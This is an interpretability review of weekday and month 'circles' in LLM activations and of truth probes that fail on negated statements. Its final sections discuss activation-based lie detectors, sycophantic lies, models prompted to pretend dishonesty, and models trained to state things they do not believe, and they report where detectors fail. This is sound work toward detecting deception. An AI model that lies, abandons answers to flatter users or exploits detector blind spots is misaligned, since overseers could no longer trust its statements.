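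The two sets of experiments are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the word for the starting day in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, before the model had copied the day elsewhere, to test whether the answer depended on the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B combines the day with the interval at the final token. A model can read "August" from a circle, convert it to 8, add 6, and convert 14 to "February".

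The circle that Engels and colleagues found for the answer also fits this account. They took it as a hint that Mistral uses something like the clock algorithm in its late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, probes find such a circle only after the addition, so the circle may just be how the model represents the finished answer.

To connect the two findings directly, researchers could move August to October on the month circle in "six months after August", run Llama-3.1-8B to layer 18, and copy the resulting activations into a sum. If the adding neurons get the month from the circle, the output should change from 14 to 16.

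Other models may add differently. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied seven cyclic tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including weekdays, months and musical notes. They found a small set of neurons for each task, with little overlap between the sets. They switched off one task's neurons during a question from another task and filled in values from a donor question. A donor with the same shift, such as two steps forward, restored much more of the lost performance than a donor with a different shift, by 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Both donors came from a task with a circular code, so the circle alone can't explain the difference.

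Desai and Pendharkar matched donors by position in the cycle, so a day halfway through the week could replace a month halfway through the year. A mechanism that stores ordinary sums would receive the wrong number from such a donor. Qwen may therefore add differently from Llama-3.1-8B, or these neurons may mainly encode the size of the shift. The study did not test for base-10 sums.

Engels and colleagues called the circle the unit of computation, a claim that the first intervention could have disproved. The claim held for the input, since moving a point on the circle changed the answer as predicted in two models. It failed for the addition in Llama-3.1-8B, clearly for months and less clearly for weekdays. Whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B add on the circle is an open question, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models share the mechanism they found. Karkada and colleagues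 write that models exploit the geometry of their representations during computation. Llama-3.1-8B does this with the number circles, but nobody has shown that it rotates a point on the calendar circle.

The failed circular probe at layer 18 resembles the failed colour probe in Othello. The failure is better explained by the model not having computed the answer month yet than by a hidden circle or a more complicated nonlinear code. At that layer the model held the number 14, and linear probes trained on ordinary sums could read that number's position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

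## Whether positions between the days mean anything

Researchers draw the weekday circle by joining seven points. The interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B measured only which day the model's output favoured, so they do not settle whether every angle on the circle represents something or only seven do.

In Anthropic's 2024 note on linear representations, Chris Olah suggested a way to tell these apart. He thought one could probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones, so the shape alone would not show which description was better. But if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature.

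This gives the circle hypothesis a prediction about activations that were not used to draw the circle. Whether the positions between days mean anything also affects which linear probes could fail because of the circle. If the ring ran continuously through the week, the answer to "is it before noon?" would change 14 times around it. A linear probe restricted to the ring's plane could not match this, because its output can change at most twice around the ring. If only the seven days mean anything, a model that represents the time of day must do so somewhere else, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can read.

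### Very early on Monday

Engels and colleagues concede that their plots of ordinary text show nothing between neighbouring days. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane in which the plain day names varied most. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the "very late" version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

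The shifts could have gone the wrong way, so this was a real test. But Engels and colleagues did not compare them with shifts caused by phrases unrelated to time, or check whether the new positions changed the model's output. Their definition of a multidimensional feature doesn't require continuity, but they looked for it because it would lower the mixture index and make the circle look more like a representation of time.

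### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and saved the activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth closed curve (a spline) through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.89 when they used straight-line distances between the activations instead.

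Next they moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and the outputs deviated about 2.7 times as much from the curve of normal outputs.

The answers were almost guaranteed to come in order. The curve is built to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way to Thursday even if the points between the averages mean nothing. The comparison with straight lines also provides little evidence about the gap between two neighbouring days, because the curved and straight paths almost coincide there. On a perfect circle with seven evenly spaced points, they are never more than a tenth of the radius apart.

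The gradual change from one day to the next is more relevant, but an even mixture of "Monday" and "Tuesday" is not the same as a time between them, such as midnight. If the last few layers convert activations into scores almost linearly, any point between two days will give a blend of their outputs, even if no real sentence produces that point. Goodfire's *Manifold steering*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the normal outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a fitted path joining them.

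In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve with some of the days left out. They steered models to random points along it and scored the resulting text from 0 to 2, according to whether it mentioned days, covered a range of them, read fluently and followed the instructions. Leaving out days lowered the score only from 1.93 to 1.84 in Gemma-3-27B and from 1.71 to 1.69 in Llama-3.1-8B. These small drops suggest that the curve's shape extends to unseen days, but the score does not measure whether the missing days reappeared in the text. In Llama, a flat subspace scored up to 1.81, higher than either curve.

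### Seven steps at layer 2

In October 2026, Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim tested continuity directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They built the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues did but steered at layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the altered activation. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B.

They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" instead of arithmetic questions, because arithmetic questions push the model to name a day and could impose seven separate answers on a continuous code. Where they read the output, weekday names had 2% of the probability in these sentences, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions.

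Moving the activation for "Monday" around the ring at a constant speed changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only when the model converted its last activation into words.

Gupta and colleagues then measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at seven places, each centred on a day. These regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times higher sensitivity was between the days than at them in each of the three models they tested.

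| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast is large only for movement along the ring. Across all directions, it is 12% in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL, so the evidence for seven quiet regions is weaker than the evidence for seven steps.

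The steps might appear only because there are seven weekday names, whose scores change a great deal as the activation moves around the circle. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed those names from the output and recalculated the probabilities. The changes became smaller but still had seven peaks. The words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names.

### Why late steering looks smooth

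Steering gave smooth changes at layer 28 and steps at layer 2, probably because many more layers run after layer 2. Suppose each layer pulls an activation slightly towards the nearest day. A point 30% of the way from Monday to Tuesday might move back to 22% after one layer and 4% after three, while a point at 70% would move to 78% and then 96%. Steering one layer before the end would then look gradual, but steering three layers before the end would look like a switch from one day to the other.

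Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, describe this pattern more generally. Moving an activation from its value for one text to its value for another often has little effect for most of the way, except for a sudden switch in the middle. Gupta and colleagues add that these plateaus sharpen with more layers between the change and the measurement.

The two experiments also steered different things. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on the arithmetic questions, steering the day named in the question at layer 2 produced stepwise changes, while steering the answer at layer 28 produced smooth ones. Changing the named day gave the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but had no effect by layer 22. Changing the answer had no effect until layer 18. The smooth result therefore concerns an answer that the model has almost finished producing, and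 does not show that the model treats the starting day as a continuous quantity.

The steps also don't prove that the model has seven separate states. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found large regions in which small changes to an activation barely affect the output, with sharp boundaries between them. Similar prompts tend to fall in the same region. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations lack the plateaus of low sensitivity that surround real ones. Low sensitivity therefore seems to distinguish activations that a model normally produces from artificial ones.

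But if every real activation has a plateau around it, seven day names will give seven plateaus whatever lies between them. A sentence about midnight might have its own plateau that the fitted curve misses. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days could depend on how the spline fills the gaps, and that nobody yet knows what causes plateaus or how reliably they identify normal activations. Searching for real sentences whose activations land between the days gives stronger evidence.

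### Clock times, divided schedules and web text

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 9 pm on Monday", using 22 different hours for each day. Later hours moved the activation towards the next day, as Engels and colleagues had found, but never by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented the time of week continuously, each hour would span about 2 degrees and midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon.

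Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size, so the small shifts may have nothing to do with the hour. This weakens the earlier result but does not quite overturn it, because Engels and colleagues had measured Mistral 7B at layer 30.

Llama's activations did encode the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. The main direction of that variation was nearly perpendicular to the plane.

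An intervention supported this. Gupta and colleagues used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the expected hour from the model's next-word probabilities. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway to a neighbouring day changed the expected hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that ran along the ring, and moved the activation the same distance along the remaining direction. This made the expected hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Moving it in a random direction changed the hour by less than 0.03 hours.

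Positions between the days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote thousands of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the balance between the two days. As the balance became more even, the activation stayed near the angle of one day and ended 21–27% closer to the centre, rather than travelling around the ring to the other day. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay near that day's angle and moved outwards again.

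For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly. The clear results come from pairs two or three days apart, so this tests the gap between neighbours such as Tuesday and Wednesday less well than it tests the longer arcs.

The inward movement fits Olah's scaling condition, and these sentences are close to the untested case where a sentence only faintly suggests Tuesday. The movement fits less well with simple addition of separate day features. Adding half-strength Monday and Wednesday vectors would give a sum that points toward Tuesday, but the activations stayed near one of the two named days.

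Plotting only the mean activations can show a continuous path between days even when no individual activations lie along it. For example, if half the activations for an evenly balanced sentence lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their mean lies at Tuesday's angle, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues avoided this mistake by analysing the two groups separately.

They also looked at 32,799 passages of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day of the week. At first the activations seemed to fill the spaces between the days, since those for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, not much less than the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each passage with each of the other six days, averaged the activations for all seven versions, and subtracted that average.

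This subtraction removes any shift that the passage gives to all seven days alike, but not a rotation, which moves each day in a different direction. After the subtraction, the typical distance fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven clusters, so the context had mostly shifted the ring without rotating it. Some rare kind of sentence could still rotate it, but there is no sign in web text that intermediate positions are common.

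### Colours, temperatures and dates

The obvious next step is to repeat these tests on something that varies continuously. If a method finds steps there too, it cannot distinguish seven separate states from a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour but leave it to future work. Other researchers have run parts of such a test.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B temperatures, ages, years and numerical colour codes. At layer 19, they moved activations in small steps between the averages for neighbouring ranges of values. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly as the temperature rose. But they also report a smooth change from Wednesday to Thursday, so this experiment doesn't distinguish temperature from weekdays, though steering at layer 2 might.

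A curve through dates is better supported than one through weekdays because there are many more dates. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, fitting a curve to half of them and checking it on the rest. Real activations therefore occur all along this curve, whereas a spline through the seven weekdays only interpolates between them. Steering Llama 2-7b along the curve influenced which year the model gave for a work's release. This shows that the model uses the order of the years, but it still answers with a whole year, so it could also be passing through a series of separate states.

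Some graded properties have no obvious discrete values. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou (2026) studied verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. Using steering vectors to move the model towards chosen amounts of bias systematically shifted which structures it preferred. Zhou found this property along a low-dimensional direction, so a continuous quantity need not be encoded along a curve.

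For images, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) follows a model's representations through 11 pictures that change gradually from yellow through orange to red. The path is consistent with a continuous code. According to the paper, training a vision model to work with language could instead have collapsed its representations into separate categories. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found a partial version of that collapse, in which colours within one named category were compressed together. A code can evidently be continuous and still cluster by colour name, so uneven sensitivity to colour differences would not by itself mean that the model represents colour as a set of separate states.

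The clearest example of meaningful intermediate positions comes from a small network that Wurgaft and colleagues trained to predict video of a car in a valley. They moved the network's activation along a fitted curve from one car position to another and turned each step back into a picture. The pictures showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line instead, the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the final position.

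An activation between those for two car positions therefore produced a picture of the car between them, which is the kind of result needed for Olah's midnight example. The pictures are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated those "outputs" from the activations, so the two sets of distances were bound to be related.

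### What is left of the circle

The results of the interventions on the starting day remain valid, since they needed only seven recognisable points. The order of the days around the ring is also real, but the word-count theory of Karkada and colleagues explains it without requiring positions between the days to mean anything.

The continuous reading has lost most of its support. By Olah's criterion, Llama's weekdays now look more like seven one-dimensional features that share a plane than like one circular feature. This conclusion covers only weekdays, which may be especially likely to form separate states because they have just seven ordinary values. Extending it to dates or colours would require the same tests.

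Wurgaft and colleagues suggest controlling nonlinear decoders by using only positions on curves fitted to natural activations, which could avoid alignment maps that fit any algorithm. This proposal is limited for weekdays because natural activations fix the seven points but not the path between them. A result that depends on that path needs separate evidence that the model's activations ever lie on it.

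In Llama, moving an activation along the weekday ring left the expected hour almost unchanged, while moving it along a single direction off the ring shifted the hour by more than an hour. So if a linear probe for "late in the day" had failed, perhaps because of poor labels, it would have been wrong to reply that the model stores the hour as a position between two weekdays. That reply would still have been a good rescue by Popper's standard, because it specified where to look and what should happen when the activation moved.

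## Truth probes that fail on negated statements, and the two-dimensional repair

In 2023, researchers found that probes able to separate true statements from false ones misjudged most statements containing "not". A year later, another group explained the errors with a second direction in the same activations.

### Worse than guessing

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt truth probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had introduced. They ran true and false statements on seven topics through Meta's language model LLaMA 30b, training each probe on six topics and testing it on the seventh. They then negated some statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three late layers.

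| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negations, with no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negations, with negations from the other topic in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negations were true, so a probe whose output was unrelated to truth would have scored about 50%. A score of 37% means that the probe's output was related to truth, but often reversed. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some property that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

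A nonlinear code is a poor explanation for this failure, because the probes were nonlinear networks with three hidden layers. The more obvious gap was the small number of negations in the training data. Even for the last row of the table, the 550 negations about companies made up only about 3% of the statements used to train the probes for scientific facts.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simpler sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and its negation. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false affirmative statements was roughly perpendicular to the one that separated true from false negations. The two directions were opposite in early layers and aligned in later ones.

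They suggested that the activations might represent both truth and something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B gives to the sentences follow this pattern, with a correlation with truth of 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for the negations.

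### A direction that changes sign

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, expressed a similar idea as a formula. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from noise,

activation = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. The product τp is 1 whenever the claim without "not" is true. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τp = 1, because "Paris is in France" is true.

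Suppose μ is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A simple probe trained only on affirmative statements points from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, so its weights are proportional to (1, 2).

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
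| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

In the affirmative statements, both coordinates rise and fall with truth, so the probe uses both. It gives more weight to the larger one and therefore misclassifies both negated statements.

More generally, the affirmative probe has weights t_G + t_P, while truth moves a negated statement's activation along t_G − t_P. Multiplying the two gives

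(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe therefore swaps true and false on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G, does no better than chance on them if the two are equally long, and works if t_P is shorter. This explanation is more specific than "truth is two-dimensional" because it implies when the probe should fail and whether its accuracy should fall to chance or below it.

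A linear probe is enough for the repair, because one trained on all four kinds of statement can classify them all correctly with the weights (1, 0). It could not do so if the model stored only polarity and the truth of the un-negated claim, since the statement's truth would then be their product, as in XOR. If all four kinds of statement are equally common, τ and τp are statistically independent. The definition that Engels and colleagues used for circles would then count the plane as two one-dimensional features, unlike the weekday circle.

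### Testing the length rule

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negations. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Between layers 4 and 10 the AUC was close to 0, so the probes scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, the probes worked well.

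The strengths of the two directions changed as we would expect from the length rule. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. The opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B fit the same sequence.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. Combining the directions for affirmative and negated statements raised the AUC on negations of new facts to 0.954. The cosine between the two original directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G, so the affirmative direction should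 generally score false negations higher than true ones, as it did here.

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer per model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern at that layer reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not universal. Probing a later layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might not have revealed the failure. But using a later layer does not always avoid it. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at all three layers they tested in a 60-layer model, which were layer 52, layer 56 and the last.

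How well probes generalize to negation also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negations, using one layer per model. The probes beat chance on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though beating chance is a weak test. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones in all but the weakest models, which again suggests that the failures were not due to a lack of flexibility in the probes.

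### Statements and models left out of the fit

Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, by fitting them separately in each. They also built a linear lie detector from short labelled statements. In 52 scenarios where a model had been given a reason to lie, the detector classified 93.8% of the responses correctly. Bürger's summary of the work gives 95% for this test, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels.

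The method has since worked on a newer model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G in Qwen3-32B, then used the same direction in 15 fine-tuned versions. On 200 held-out statements, the AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But with false positives limited to 1%, the median detection rate was only 50%, so a high AUC does not make the direction a dependable lie detector.

Researchers have also checked whether models represent negation in other grammatical forms. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that probes in the middle layers of recent multilingual models distinguished affirmative from negated text perfectly, and that most worked across languages. In Chinese examples that expressed negation with a prefix or an antonym instead of a separate word, an intervention still reversed the model's output in 30 of 44 cases. These experiments concern polarity, which the formula includes in μ, and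 do not test whether t_G separates the true sentences from the false ones.

### One general truth or two separate ones

Classifying all four kinds of statement correctly with t_G is not enough to show that the model uses t_G as a feature. Suppose a model has no general truth feature, and stores the truth of affirmative statements along (1, 0) and the truth of negated statements along (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) would still classify all four kinds correctly, even though its direction is only the sum of two unrelated features.

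A reader of Bürger's summary on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, warned that if t_G were a combination of other features, a probe could fail when the kind of text changed, for example from English to French. Bürger agreed that he could not rule this out, but pointed to the transfer to new topics, other statement types and realistic lies. The later layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provide further evidence for a general direction. A probe trained on those layers without any negated statements can still classify negated statements correctly, which we would not expect if the two kinds of truth were unrelated.

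Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, recovered three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7b from statements about cities, corresponding to truth, the truth of the un-negated claim, and polarity. Polarity was already part of μ, so it is not a third truth direction.

Finding three directions is also less surprising than it sounds, because the averages of four groups always fit in a space of at most three dimensions. Any four averages can be written as a centre plus or minus vectors for truth, polarity and their product. For a single topic, this formula therefore fits the averages exactly even if the model's representation of truth has no useful structure.

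The formula can be tested when several topics have to share t_G and t_P. Six topics with four kinds of statement each give 24 averages. The formula has 14 vectors to fit them, one μ for each of the 12 combinations of topic and polarity plus the two shared directions. It can't match all 24 averages unless the topics have a common structure.

### Sums, flattery and pretended dishonesty

Poulis and colleagues found further failures with claims that required arithmetic or counting, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes could separate true from false only in later layers than for simple facts, and they transferred less well between tasks as the number of steps increased. At an early layer, the model may not have worked out the answer yet, as with the month questions in Llama-3.1-8B, so these results need not mean that truth has another dimension.

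Vicidomini argues that truth needs more dimensions for facts a model does not know and for mixed collections of facts. On one such mixture, a single axis had an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.841 for logistic regression on the whole activation. But logistic regression also computes a single weighted sum, so the gap shows that the first axis was poorly chosen for that data and does not show that reading truth requires two dimensions.

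*From Directions to Cones* (2025) offers more direct evidence that models represent truth in several dimensions. It identifies a set of directions for true and false statements and intervenes on each one to check that it affects the model's behaviour. These directions could still carry different information, such as truth in one and confidence in another.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, with an AUC of about 0.55 in both cases.

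Ying and colleagues propose that models contain many truth directions, ranging from general to specific. They argue that a general direction may exist even when a probe transfers poorly, since the probe may have failed to find it, and that good transfer does not rule out specific directions. Both points are correct, but together they mean that neither good nor poor transfer counts against the hypothesis.

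As evidence for a general direction, they trained one probe on all the domains together, and it performed well on each. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one probe can work on several domains that share no truth direction. The (1, 1) probe does this for two domains, and a probe on an activation with 8,192 numbers could do it for a handful, provided that their truth directions do not conflict and noise is low. The successful transfers among the five kinds of truth are better evidence, because those probes had no training examples from the domain they were tested on.

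Steering along domain-specific truth directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general truth direction made it slightly less confident in them. The direction that predicts truth across the widest range of domains may therefore not be one the model uses to answer.

### When another direction predicts nothing

A probe trained on the pretended-dishonesty prompts had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. One could propose the same kind of repair as for negation, with a direction whose sign changes when the user asks for dishonesty.

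The simplest form of this proposal already has a problem. Under the length rule, if two probes each point from the average false activation to the average true one, they should either both succeed or both score below chance on each other's test sets. But the reverse transfer, from ordinary truths to pretended dishonesty, was close to chance rather than clearly below it. This does not refute the proposal, because Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, whose weights need not follow the difference between averages. The example still shows how adding a direction to explain one failure can lead to a further prediction.

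Fewer such predictions remain as directions are added. Suppose researchers test truth in affirmative and negated statements, in English and French, which gives four settings, each with its own direction from false to true. If truth has one direction everywhere, a probe fitted in one setting should work in the other three. If it fails, a defender could keep the shared direction and add three more: one that changes sign with negation, one with language, and one with the product of the two. The formula then has as many directions as there are settings, so it fits any result.

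With only the first three, one prediction is left:

truth in negated French = truth in negated English + truth in affirmative French − truth in affirmative English

Researchers could fit the right-hand side, compute the direction for negated French, and test it on statements they had not used. Adding a fourth direction would make that test impossible. Ten yes/no properties of a text would give 1,024 settings, and researchers could keep adding directions until they had one for each.

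By this count, the original repair had as many directions as settings to explain, with two directions for affirmative and negated statements. It became progressive in Lakatos's sense because the same directions also had to work across topics, and because their relative lengths explained where the probes failed in models and layers that Bürger and colleagues had not examined.

A direction for sycophantic lies would need to pass a similar test. In Ying and colleagues' data, the user claims expertise in a scientific or technical subject and states a preferred answer. A direction fitted to those conversations should also detect the model giving in to a user who claims no expertise, or who wants agreement about history. *Did you lie?* tested detectors on 13 models trained to say things they showed signs of not believing. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these trained-in lies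 than on lies requested in a prompt. Adding a direction fitted to those 13 models would explain the drop only if it also detected lies from a fourteenth such model.
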